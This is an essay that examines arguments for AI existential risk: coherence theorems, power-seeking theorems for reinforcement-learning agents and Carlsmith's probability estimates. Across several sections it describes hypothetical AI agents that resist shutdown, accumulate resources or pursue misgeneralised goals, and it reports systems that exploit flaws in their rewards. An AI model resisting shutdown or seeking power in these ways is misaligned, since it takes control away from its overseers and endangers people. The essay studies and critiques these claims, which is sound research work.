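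Katja Grace accepted that coherence doesn't logically imply goal-directed behaviour, but argued that it could still make such behaviour more likely. In one example, an AI assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than they had for $5. Someone could invent a utility function that ranks this exact sequence of choices highest. But if the assistant wants a good membership and a low price, and weighs them inconsistently, both the assistant and its makers have a reason to fix the inconsistency.

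Grace expected such an agent to become a less wasteful version of itself that pursues its goals more effectively, not one that values twitching. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, similarly argued that if it is useful to model something as a maximizer, its behaviour will seem goal-directed. Modelling the twitching robot that way isn't useful, because writing down its utility function would require knowing every twitch in advance.

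This reply is much weaker than the original argument, as Grace said. The strength of the pressure is unknown, and hundreds of thousands of years of evolution and culture have not made humans consistent about gambles like the ones with $1 million and $5 million. The reply also applies only to systems that have something like internal preferences, not just habits of behaviour. But researchers could test it, for instance by measuring whether AI systems become more consistent as they become more capable.

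### Whether AI would bother to avoid exploitation

Adam Bales, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, gave the argument its fullest academic treatment in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023), a working paper that *Philosophical Studies* published in 2025. Bales set out three premises and rejected all of them: that a money pump supports each of the four axioms, that advanced AI will avoid being exploitable, and that knowing an AI maximizes expected utility helps to predict its actions.

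Bales found no money pump that works against agents that violate continuity. Such an agent might pay a cent to avoid any chance of disaster, however small. That may be odd, but the agent gets a lower chance of disaster for each cent, so it suffers no guaranteed loss.

The second premise treats immunity to money pumps as something a capable AI would have whatever it costs. Bales compared the costs and benefits. A money pump needs a trader who knows about the flaw and can offer the right trades, and an agent without the flaw can still fall for fraud or give in to threats. Companies survive fierce competition even though their boards often vote by majority, which can produce cycles:

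| Board member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | X | Y | Z |
| Bob | Y | Z | X |
| Carol | Z | X | Y |

Two of the three board members prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. A rival could in theory exploit this board as a trader exploits the pizza eater. Companies presumably keep majority voting because such exploitation is rare or because voting has other advantages. Bales called the comparison suggestive rather than decisive, and a company board is a loose analogy for an AI that engineers have trained to perform well. But making an AI fully consistent also takes effort and computing power that its makers could use to improve it in other ways.

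Bales rejected the third premise for the same reason as Shah, but disagreed with Thornley about completeness. He suspected that a money pump argument for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to model an AI's behaviour, so the critics don't agree on which axiom is weak.

The claim that Bales thought could survive is close to Grace's position. Training will probably push AI towards acting like a maximizer, especially in situations it meets often or where people are likely to exploit it. To predict anything from this, a forecaster also has to specify the AI's likely goals. Bales suggested that the expected-utility model might add little if forecasters had good evidence about those goals.

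### How long the claim stood

About fifteen years passed between Omohundro's first paper and Thornley's post. Finding the mistake did not require advanced mathematics, because the axioms are part of the statement of each theorem. Thornley listed fourteen papers and posts that had made or repeated the claim, including Shah's and Grace's. Even sceptical specialists had apparently accepted the theorems without checking them. Shah, for example, had written that anyone who departs from expected utility theory must be following a dominated strategy, in the same post that criticised what others inferred from this.

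There is also some direct evidence that the theorems helped deflect criticism. When Wentworth nominated Yudkowsky's essay for LessWrong's annual review, he wrote that most objectors knew only the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, whose assumptions he agreed were too strong, and didn't know about others such as the complete class theorem. But the complete class theorem also assumes completeness, so the objectors were right at least on this point. In a published discussion in 2021, Yudkowsky said that his essay had failed to persuade people because they hadn't done as many homework problems as he had. A critic who hears this has to study more before anyone will consider the objection.

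Economists had studied preferences without completeness since at least 1962, and Wentworth himself wrote about them on LessWrong in 2019, so the gap wasn't hidden. A simpler explanation may be that many readers didn't check the premise because they didn't think it was decisive. Someone can expect companies to build goal-directed AI because it would be profitable, without believing that any theorem requires it. In that case, losing the theorem weakens the claim that dangerous goals are inevitable, but not the commercial argument.

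The people who corrected the claim mostly came from outside the group that had made it. Thornley and Bales trained as philosophers, and philosophers had argued about these axioms for decades. Thornley wrote the post on a fellowship for philosophers set up by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. So the field paid for the criticism and published it on its own forum, where Habryka and Yudkowsky replied in the comments. Critics in some of the economics cases got a worse reception.

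Later arguments changed only partly. Bales's weaker version has reached the academic literature. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) cites Bales as a source of doubt that AI agents are well modelled as optimizing goals, and notes that many arguments about AI seeking power still assume they are. Forum posts still linked to Yudkowsky's essay in June 2026, and Yudkowsky did not concede the point in his exchange with Thornley.

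Thornley has since proposed using this gap in the argument by deliberately training AI to have incomplete preferences. Such an AI would have preferences only between futures in which it runs for the same length of time. It would not prefer a later shutdown to an earlier one, so it would have little reason to stop people from switching it off.

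## Do theorems show that most AI agents would seek power?

An AI that maximizes expected utility may still be harmless, like Rohin Shah's twitching robot, but harmless goals might be rare. According to the thesis of instrumental convergence, which Nick Bostrom stated in 2012, some means, such as staying in operation or gaining resources, serve almost any goal. Bostrom concluded that many intelligent agents would probably pursue those means. If he is right, an AI with an unknown goal would probably resist shutdown.

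Shah later helped to turn this idea into mathematics in a five-author paper led by Alexander Turner, then at Oregon State University. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proved that in many simple environments most goals favour keeping options open and avoiding shutdown.

### States, rewards and power

The theorem is about Markov decision processes, which are common models in reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act by receiving rewards. Such a model has a finite set of states, such as all the possible screens in Pac-Man. In each state the agent chooses an action, which determines the next state or the odds of several next states. A reward function gives every state a number. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and an optimal policy yields the highest possible total reward. A discount rate, γ, sets how much future rewards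 count. If γ is 0.5, a reward counts half as much one step away as it does now, and a quarter as much two steps away.

Suppose an agent can either shut down or carry on. If it carries on, it reaches a junction with three doors and stays permanently behind whichever one it chooses, so there are four possible end states. If every state has a random reward between 0 and 1, and γ is so close to 1 that only the end state matters, each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Carrying on is therefore best three-quarters of the time, and shutting down a quarter.

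Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure the power of a state, they work out the best result an agent could get from there under each reward function, and take the average:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from state s. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the formula subtracts because the agent is already there and can't change it. The fraction at the front converts the total into an average per step. After shutdown the agent has no choices, so its average reward is 1/2. At the junction it can take the best of three random rewards, which is 3/4 on average, so carrying on leads to more power than shutting down.

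An action that leads to more power can be the worse choice. In one of the paper's counterexamples, one route gives the agent access to three places where it could stay, and another leads more directly to two of them. The first route has more power (3/4 versus 2/3), but the second is better for two-thirds of random goals because the first is a detour for those goals. The theorem therefore requires the environment to have a certain structure, such as a fork where each path leads to different end states.

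### Counting the ways to swap rewards

The toy case assumes that rewards are independent random draws, as did early versions of the theorem. The published version instead takes any reward function and counts the ways its rewards can be rearranged among the states. For example, rewards of 9, 5, 2 and 0 can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. Six of these put the 9 on shutdown, and the other 18 put it behind one of the doors.

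The general proof works by pairing arrangements. If an arrangement makes shutdown best, swapping shutdown's reward with the reward behind the first door makes carrying on best. Each arrangement that favours shutdown has its own partner that favours carrying on, so carrying on can't be in the minority. In the theorem, "most" means that whichever reward function someone starts from, at least as many arrangements of its rewards favour the path with more options as favour the other path.

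Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man. Touching a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leads to thousands of other states, so most reward functions favour avoiding the ghosts, even though most of these functions look nothing like the game's real score. They suggest that people might not be able to switch off a misbehaving AI, since agents of the kind they studied "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". They also conjecture that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

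The paper acknowledges the gap between the theorem and this warning. A footnote notes that the count weights every arrangement equally, although some may be more likely in practice. The discussion adds that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that this may be hard. The conclusion states that the results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. Getting from the theorem to the warning requires assuming that a real AI's goal resembles a random pick from the arrangements, and the paper offers little evidence for that assumption.

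### The Dreamland objection

David Thorstad challenges the count by adding harmless states to it. Thorstad's example replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of states that an agent can enter and move around in but never leave. Every state in Dreamland stands for something harmless, such as counting sheep. A simple version keeps the shutdown state from the toy case and adds twelve harmless end states.

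| | Shutdown is best | One of the three doors is best | A harmless new state is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four end states | 1/4 | 3/4 | – |
| Sixteen end states | 1/16 | 3/16 | 3/4 |

An agent also has more power in Dreamland than at the junction, since the best of twelve random rewards averages 12/13. The reasoning behind the warning about shutdown now implies that most agents would go to Dreamland and stay there.

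Thorstad says this leaves defenders of the argument with two options. They can accept that most agents would choose Dreamland, but then engineers could remove the danger by telling an AI about Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and would value them similarly. In that case the number of states doesn't predict what an agent will do, and the original argument loses its support too.

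The second option is much more plausible, and Thorstad has some sympathy with it. If the twelve new states always share the same reward, they amount to one random draw instead of twelve. That leaves five draws in all, so the chance that Dreamland is best falls from 75% to 20%. The result depends on how the modeller divides the world into states and on which of those states an agent would treat as different.

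A defender can reply that this division isn't arbitrary. A running AI could bring about an enormous variety of futures that differ in ways that matter for many goals, whereas ways of counting sheep do not. The reply is reasonable, but it depends on a claim about which differences matter to real AI systems, which the theorem can't establish.

### From useful means to catastrophe

Thorstad's paper of 2026 separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often run together:

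- **Goal realization:** Some things, such as money or power, would help an agent to achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal pursuit:** A wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** A wide range of agents are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad could use money to achieve many goals but wouldn't rob a bank, even with no chance of getting caught, because fairness, other people's welfare and the law matter too. Most people want some money, few would rob a bank for it, and very few want to rule the world. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AI systems would seek power on the scale of ruling the world, so evidence that power is useful is not enough. Someone worried about AI could answer that an AI might lack the values that hold people back, which may be true but is an additional premise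 about how AI systems turn out.

Thorstad also objects that Turner and colleagues prove a different premise from the one the argument needs, which he calls "premise shifting". Their result is most useful for showing that an AI that already wants something catastrophic would resist shutdown. This answers people who say that we could switch a dangerous AI off, but it doesn't show that an AI would want anything catastrophic. Seeking power, as the paper defines it, doesn't imply catastrophic aims either, since an agent that puts itself in the best position to save the whales is also seeking power.

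Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. Suppose someone can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Only six of the 24 ways to assign those numbers make helping her the best choice, so "most" arrangements favour a crime. But this person's decency isn't luck, because their character and upbringing made the other arrangements very unlikely. Similarly, most rearrangements of a well-trained AI's values might be terrible even if its training never came close to producing any of them.

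This objection seems right about what the count can prove, but it doesn't show that training will reliably produce good values. A pessimist can still argue that it won't. That argument would be about training, and the number of bad arrangements would add little to it.

Some objections disappeared along the way. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, listed five, of which premise shifting and the Dreamland problem remain under their own headings in 2026. The three that lost their headings are:

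- the "wise fool" problem, that the theorems treat AI as clever enough to overpower humanity but simple enough to model with basic reinforcement learning;
- designer neutrality, that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build AI and the choices they make;
- amorality, that the theorems apply mainly to agents with little moral understanding or motivation.

Much of the last two remains in the objection about swapped values, and the old lady comes from the passage on amorality. The wise fool problem was the easiest of the three to answer, because a theorem about which actions are optimal is not about how simply an agent thinks.

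The 2024 paper also criticised an older theorem, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, about an agent that moves resources between regions of a universe. In their example, the agent can use up one unit of order in one region to create one unit in another. If it values a unit at 1 where humans live and at 3 elsewhere, it gains 2 from every transfer, so it uses up everything in the human region. If the two values are swapped, it moves resources to the humans instead. The alarming conclusion therefore depends on these values, which the theorem leaves open. Thorstad replied that designers would presumably choose them and could make the human one large.

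### Turner's second thoughts

Turner explained the theorem to a wider audience in *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a post on LessWrong. The post originally claimed without qualification that optimal policies tend to seek power. Vanessa Kosoy and Shah pointed out that Turner had misinterpreted one of the results behind this claim. Turner quickly amended the post and later published a counterexample in which about 91% of agents take a path that leaves them with no further choices. People could see that the original claim was false whatever their views on AI.

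In May 2023 Turner added a much more damaging note to the top of the post. He called the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", and warned that it gives a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning.

In the theorem, the reward function is the agent's goal, because an optimal policy is by definition one that earns the most reward. In real training, developers use reward to adjust a system after it acts, so that it becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward. The system's resulting goal need not be reward or whatever the developers were rewarding. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It also learned to value collecting keys, and in places with plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. Nobody could have predicted this by working out the optimal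 policy for the reward function.

Turner's point weakens the theorem's link to real AI. But if trained systems don't simply adopt the reward function as their goal, developers who choose a good reward function may still get a system with a bad goal.

A 2022 follow-up by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli had already dropped the assumption that agents behave optimally. It instead assumes that agents are retargetable, which means that changing some setting, such as the reward function, can redirect them from one outcome to another. In the toy case, an agent that always picks the end state with the lowest reward also avoids shutdown in 18 of the 24 arrangements. So does an agent that only tends to pick better end states, if "avoids" means that it is more likely to avoid shutdown than it would be if shutdown had the highest reward. Both results hold because changing the rewards can direct the agent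 towards any of the four end states, and three of them require it to keep running.

Turner considers the follow-up's treatment of reward more realistic, but the paper still counts reward settings and gives no probabilities for which ones developers will use. Thorstad quotes a passage in which Turner and Tadepalli apply the result to advanced trained agents. They call this speculation, and it depends on whether different reward settings would train different internal goals into an agent. Developers do not pick settings at random, and they test the trained agent and try again if they dislike it. The follow-up therefore answers the objection that real agents aren't optimal, but not the objection about swapped values.

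### Narrower theorems

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow asked which instrumental goals still follow if almost nothing is known about an agent's desires. According to Thorstad, Gallow found only three: preserving options, preserving the agent's current goals, and leaving less of the future to chance. Gallow also argues that disempowering humanity might not preserve options, because an AI that got rid of people would lose every future in which it trades or works with them. And an AI that tends to keep its options open won't necessarily try to make them as secure as possible.

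Some definitions of power make instrumental convergence trivial. If power just means the ability to achieve your ends at no cost, every agent has a reason to want it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, quotes Gallow on this danger and looks for a definition that is less trivial but still general. Tarsney assumes that agents maximize expected utility, while doubting the coherence argument for that assumption. In the model, an agent's utilities are random in the sense that no outcome is more likely than another to get a high value, no pattern of values is ruled out in advance, and the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

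In this framework, a position gives an agent a set of lotteries it can bring about. If one position offers every lottery that another does plus some others, a random agent is more likely to choose the first, because it can't do worse there and under some goals does better. If the first position extends the agent's abilities in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, a random agent is practically certain to choose it and would accept at least a small risk to get it.

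Real choices rarely look like this, because gaining one option usually means giving up another. Tarsney therefore also compares positions after relabelling the outcomes, much as Turner and colleagues do, and finds that having more options then counts for less. Suppose one path gives a 1/2 chance of outcome X, a 1/3 chance of Y and a 1/6 chance of Z. Another path offers a choice between two lotteries over X, Y and Z, one with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and the other with chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If we swap X and Y in the first path's lottery, the second path includes that lottery and one more. But agents that prefer X take the first path and agents that prefer Y take the second, so a random agent is equally likely to take either. Tarsney proves that the more powerful position is strictly more likely to attract a random agent if, after relabelling, its options extend beyond the other's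 in every direction.

Tarsney's final theorem shows that no complete ranking of positions by power correctly predicts, for every pair of positions, which one a random agent is more likely to choose. For example, suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes and must choose between two kinds of influence. The agent can rule out one outcome and face equal chances of the other three, or it can raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each.

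| Expected utility | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome to 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased agent (three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard-to-please agent (one outcome worth 1, three worth 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first agent wants protection against the one bad outcome, while the second wants a better chance of the one good outcome. We can't tell which choice is more likely without knowing more about where the agent's utilities come from.

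Tarsney concludes that the thesis about power contains "an element of truth" but may not predict much. The main exception is an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most expected-utility maximizers would find that very attractive unless it required great sacrifices or they already expected to do well without it. If advanced AI systems have many rivals of similar strength, as people do, much less follows from the theorems. So the forecast depends partly on whether one AI could get far ahead of everyone else, which is a question about technology and politics.

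Tarsney also notes that one agent's power doesn't have to come at another's expense. If everyone sharing a pizza would accept anyone's choice of topping, each of them has absolute power over the topping. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, so a proof that AI would seek power doesn't by itself prove that it would disempower humans.

Like the earlier theorems, these assume ignorance about an agent's goals. Tarsney doesn't argue that real AI systems will have random or nearly random goals, and says their goals might turn out to be well aligned with human values. But precise odds may not matter much for policy. As Tarsney remarks, a 50% chance that the first superintelligent AI would seek power is already more than enough to worry about.

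### What the behaviour of AI systems can add

The theorems don't show what training produces, so evidence from real systems should matter more than further proofs. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on AI governance, treats instrumental convergence as an established thesis, then reports a review of the evidence. The review found many systems that had exploited flaws in their instructions or rewards, and growing evidence that goals learned in training can go wrong in new situations. It found no clear example of full, intentional power-seeking, and suggested this was probably because systems were not yet sophisticated enough.

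That explanation may be correct, but it makes the thesis hard to test. If power-seeking would confirm the thesis and its absence only means that systems are still too weak, no result counts against the thesis. To make the thesis testable, supporters would need to say how capable a system must be before they expect it to seek power. The review also gives sceptics little support, because the absence of power-seeking in earlier systems is weak evidence about more capable ones.

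Thorstad tried a small test of the opposite kind. Stuart Russell had imagined a superintelligent AI that gives everyone tumours to cure cancer quickly. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that such a model can recognise that a badly worded goal has limits, but much weaker evidence about what a model would do if it had tools, a long task and a reason to hide its intentions, since a system can describe the right action without taking it.

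A better experiment would give models many unrelated tasks and record how often they resist shutdown or acquire access they don't need. Doing so across most tasks would support the claim about goal pursuit, but it wouldn't show that the theorems explain the behaviour, because a model might have learned it from stories about AI or from training that rewarded finishing tasks. Researchers could test the counting argument by adding a large number of harmless ways to stop. Models should then stop more often if the number of options matters, and if they don't, something else is driving the behaviour.

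### Whether the theorem protected a premise

Readers had hoped that the theorem would open the debate to outsiders. One commenter on Turner's post thought that AI researchers had been hard to engage partly because there was nothing rigorous for them "to build on or criticize". Another praised the work for helping instrumental convergence withstand closer scrutiny from outside. But the mathematics made this familiar claim harder for at least one reader to examine. The reader, called Ofer, replied that instrumental convergence was a very simple idea, but that hours of study had not been enough to understand the paper.

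There is some evidence that the mathematics drew specialists' attention away from the weakest premise too. John Wentworth's long review criticised the model for treating the whole world as a single undivided state, which makes it hard to represent resources or agents competing for them. Turner agreed. The objection is serious because a model without separate people and resources can't show an AI taking resources from people. But Wentworth also called the post excellent and did not question its treatment of reward as the agent's goal. Turner's own note rejecting that treatment, which required knowledge of how training works rather than of the proof, came more than three years after the first version of the paper.

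There is limited evidence, though, that the theorem shielded the argument from challenge. "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" states plainly that it doesn't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power, and its footnote about equal weights anticipates part of Thorstad's case. Many people also accepted instrumental convergence long before the theorem existed, so they may have kept believing it for other reasons.

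When critics did examine the link with real AI, the theorem's exact definitions helped them. Thorstad could build Dreamland only because the theorem specifies what counts as having more options, and anyone can check that Dreamland qualifies. Tarsney could identify which kinds of power attract random agents and prove that no complete ranking exists. Bostrom's original sentence, about "a wide range of final goals", is too vague for either kind of analysis. It seems that the theorem's difficulty and correct proof helped a doubtful picture of training escape attention for a few years, and that the theorem's precision then helped critics say what was missing.

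Even then, the mathematics could not settle what the result meant for safety. Another commenter on Turner's post suggested presenting the theorems as good news, because most people would like AI to avoid irreversible changes and the theorems show that keeping options open tends to be optimal. The commenter expected that people with different views about AI might draw quite different conclusions from the same proofs. Turner answered that an agent eventually uses up its options to reach the outcome it wants. The commenter then proposed an environment in which only one path is reversible, and expected more goals to favour that path than any other, though not necessarily most goals.

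## Do numbers on each premise bring the two sides closer?

Nobody can work out the probability of a catastrophe from the theorems about coherence and power-seeking. Joseph Carlsmith tried to estimate it in 2021, in a report for his employer, Open Philanthropy. He split the argument into six premises in ordinary language, without relying on the idea that AI maximizes utility, and gave each premise a probability. He said he did this mainly to help people disagree productively.

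The premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans and understand what power over people would let them do. Each probability is conditional on the premises above it being true.

| Premise | What it claims about the period up to 2070 | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|---|
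| Timing | It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems. | 65% |
| Incentives | People have strong reasons to build them. | 80% |
| Alignment difficulty | It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use. | 40% |
| Serious failures | Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage. | 65% |
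| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% |
| Catastrophe | That loss is an existential catastrophe. | 95% |

The total is the product of the six numbers:

0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.051

Someone who is now certain that such systems are coming can replace the 65% with 100%, which raises the total from 5.1% to 7.9%. Someone who puts alignment difficulty at 80% gets 10.3%, and someone who puts disempowerment at 5% gets 0.6%. Changing a single premise can bring the total close to zero but can't raise it above 12.8%, so a sceptic needs to win the argument about only one premise, while a worried reader needs to win it about several. This asymmetry is fair if a catastrophe requires all six things to happen.

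Carlsmith called his numbers unstable. Low and high values for the premises gave totals from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to over 10%. His note gave only the new total, so readers couldn't tell which premises he had changed his mind about, even though the list of premises was meant to make such changes visible.

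### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy published twelve reviews of the draft. The reviewers' estimates of the total risk ran from 0.00002% to more than 77%, so the highest was nearly four million times the lowest. The reviewers included the philosophers David Wallace and David Thorstad, an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project.

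| | Kokotajlo | Wallace | Engineer | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | 77% | 10% | 90% | 75% |
| Incentives | 90% | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Alignment difficulty | 75% | 30% | 80% | 0.1% |
| Serious failures | 90% | 95% | 10% | 30% |
| Disempowerment | 95% | 75% | 90% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 98% | – | 70% | 98% |
| Reviewer's own total | 65% | 2% | 2% | 0.00002% |

Wallace and the engineer reached similar totals for different reasons. Wallace doubted that such systems would exist by 2070, whereas the engineer expected them but thought early warnings would lead people to prevent serious failures. If both became certain that the systems would exist by then, Wallace's other numbers would imply a risk of about 17% (leaving out the last premise, which Wallace didn't estimate), and the engineer's only 2.5%. News of rapid AI progress should therefore worry Wallace far more than the engineer.

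The product of Kokotajlo's six numbers is about two million times the product of Thorstad's. The two writers almost agree about timing and agree exactly about whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe. They differ by a factor of 750 on alignment difficulty, 190 on disempowerment, 4.5 on incentives and 3 on serious failures. In the review, Thorstad asked for a better positive argument for instrumental convergence, and later pressed the same objection in the 2026 paper on the power-seeking theorems.

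The numbers made it quick to see where these disagreements were, but the reasons for them were in the written reviews. Wallace, for example, suspected that people won't be able to build such systems until they understand an AI's motivations quite well. If so, the arrival of the systems would be evidence that alignment is manageable. A reader who sees only a 10% and a 30% would not guess that Wallace thinks the two premises are connected.

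### Whether a long list lowers the answer

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects the whole method. He says it rests on the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone makes almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. The article *Multiple stage fallacy* takes its example from the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to become the Republican candidate for president, and gave him at most a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1.6%, which Silver reported as 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. By Silver's estimates, his chance should then have been 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

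When people estimate the probability of a later step, they can fail to adjust enough for the earlier steps having come true. Suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails, and nobody knows which. The chance of six heads in a row is 1/2, not 1/64, because the first toss settles the rest. Similarly, anyone who estimates Carlsmith's fifth premise has to imagine a world in which AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage despite everything people did to prevent it. That world is probably worse at handling AI than ours seems today. People also hesitate to give any single step 95% or more, so each extra step lowers the final probability. And the event may not need every step. For example, Trump won enough delegates to avoid the convention fight that Silver had listed as the last step.

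Yudkowsky concludes that this is a "doomed methodology" that people shouldn't use. One failed forecast can't show that, especially one he chose after an unlikely candidate had started winning. Multiplying the probabilities is also correct if each one takes the earlier steps into account. Carlsmith knew about the problem, and answered that using very few premises, or estimating the total directly, can hide how many separate things have to happen. Without the list, we would also lose what showed that Wallace and the engineer disagreed.

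Nate Soares applied the objection to Carlsmith's report in his review, *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Carlsmith had added an appendix that merges the six premises into three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. Soares gave the same three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, for a total of 77%. He then made quick estimates for the six-premise version and got 69%, a lower total even though he was looking out for the effect of a longer list. He thought both totals were too low.

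Other forecasters show a similar pattern. Kokotajlo's probabilities for the six premises multiply to 44%, well below his overall estimate of 65%. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked 21 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, about the premises. Carlsmith (2023) reported in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that their median answers multiply to about 0.2%, but their median probability for all six premises being true was 1%. These gaps have other possible causes. Kokotajlo may have included disasters that don't fit the six premises, and the product of the superforecasters' medians need not equal the median of their overall estimates.

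Soares's deeper complaint was about which outcome gets the list. Carlsmith's appendix also contains versions that ask how likely things are to go well. But in those versions any one of several lucky breaks is enough to save humanity, so a person who gives each of six lucky breaks a 50% chance ends up 98% sure of survival. Soares suggested listing what survival requires instead. As an illustration, humanity might need at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Someone who gives these 50%, 75% and 60% gets:

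0.5 × 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.225

This leaves a 77.5% chance of disaster, even though none of the three numbers looks pessimistic.

Carlsmith replied that this depends on a further claim, that humanity needs all three things, and that nobody should be certain of it. If there is a 30% chance of surviving when at least one of them is missing, the chance of disaster falls from 77.5% to 54%. He also thought that some predictions need many things to happen and others don't, so the list of premises has to suit the subject. A prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you deserves a very low probability. If one hidden factor drives several premises, that factor should itself be a premise. In Trump's case, that factor might have been his unusual effectiveness as a campaigner. For AI, Carlsmith's candidates included very rapid progress and general incompetence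 in society's response, but he saw little reason for the technical difficulty of alignment to depend on timing or on the quality of that response.

This seems the better position, but it makes a critic's job harder. Anyone can replace 40% with 80% and see how the result changes. To show that the list of premises is wrong, a critic has to propose another list and argue that it fits the world better, and no calculation can settle which list does.

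The premises also leave out some routes to disaster. Companies might release dangerous systems that don't look attractive, or researchers might build them out of curiosity without a strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore treated his total as a lower bound and would have added a percentage point or two. The forecaster Eli Lifland put Carlsmith's scenario at 30% and all existential catastrophes involving AI at 35–40%.

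*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how listing more routes to disaster can inflate the estimated risk. If someone lists ten independent routes and gives each a 10% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. A worried author can raise the total by thinking of more routes, just as a sceptical author can lower it by thinking of more steps. In *A model-based approach to AI existential risk*, people who discussed an interactive version of Carlsmith's model agreed that its structure favours optimism. They recommended balancing it with a structure that favours pessimism, rather than replacing it, and giving evidence from outside the model, such as interest rates, as much weight as the model itself.

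### Uncertainty about the probabilities

Alex Bates, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as Froolow, raised a different problem in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* in 2022. Carlsmith gave one number for each premise, but people are very unsure what those numbers should be. Bates argued that this uncertainty can span several orders of magnitude, and that an average is then misleading.

A made-up case with two premises shows why. Suppose each premise is either 1% or 99% likely, we have no idea which, and the two are unrelated. The average for each is 50%, so the usual calculation gives a total risk of 25%. But there are four equally likely cases:

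| | Second premise 1% | Second premise 99% |
|---|---|---|
| First premise 1% | 0.01% | 0.99% |
| First premise 99% | 0.99% | 98% |

The risk is below 1% in three of the four cases, and the average is high only because of the fourth. Bates reached a similar conclusion about AI, giving a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI and a better than even chance that the true risk is below 3%. This was a radical claim, because Bates was writing for a contest whose organisers regarded a move to 7% or 35% as a major change.

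It's less reassuring than it sounds. Someone buying insurance against the disaster in the table should pay a price based on 25%, because in one case out of four it is almost certain to happen. Readers questioned Bates's averaging for this reason. One commenter on *Dissolving AI Risk*, the forum version of the essay, asked whether any sensible meaning of probability supports taking a geometric mean across possible worlds. In the example, that means converting the four risks to odds, multiplying them and taking the fourth root, which gives about 2.6% instead of 25%. Another reader replied that the method is a good default for combining forecasts by equally well-informed people, but has exceptions. The four possible worlds in the example look like an exception, since only one of them is real.

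The result also depends on how the premises' probabilities are correlated. If the two premises in the example always had the same probability, only the top-left and bottom-right cases would remain, and the average risk would be 49%. Carlsmith also tried sampling from ranges, and warned that it misses some of these correlations.

Bates's first essay kept Carlsmith's structure fixed. A commenter objected that doubts about the structure would probably raise the estimate a lot. For instance, if there is a 30% chance that the model is wrong, and the risk is 10% if it is, Ord and colleagues' formula for flawed arguments would raise the estimate from 1.6% to 4.1%.

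In a second essay, Bates agreed that structure mattered and complained that people had spent too much effort refining parameters and too little on the model around them. To test this, Bates took a partly developed criticism from the forum, that Carlsmith's model ignores time, and built a new version that includes it. The estimated risk fell from 9.8% to 6.7% without any new evidence about AI. Timing plausibly does affect the risk. Soares told Carlsmith that he would give humanity much better odds if human-level AI came after 2070.

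Bates showed that an available improvement had gone unused, which supports the complaint about neglect. But the improvement lowered the risk by only about a third, whereas the reviewers' choices of parameters changed it by a factor of millions. People may argue about parameters because that is where they disagree most.

### Whether people change their minds

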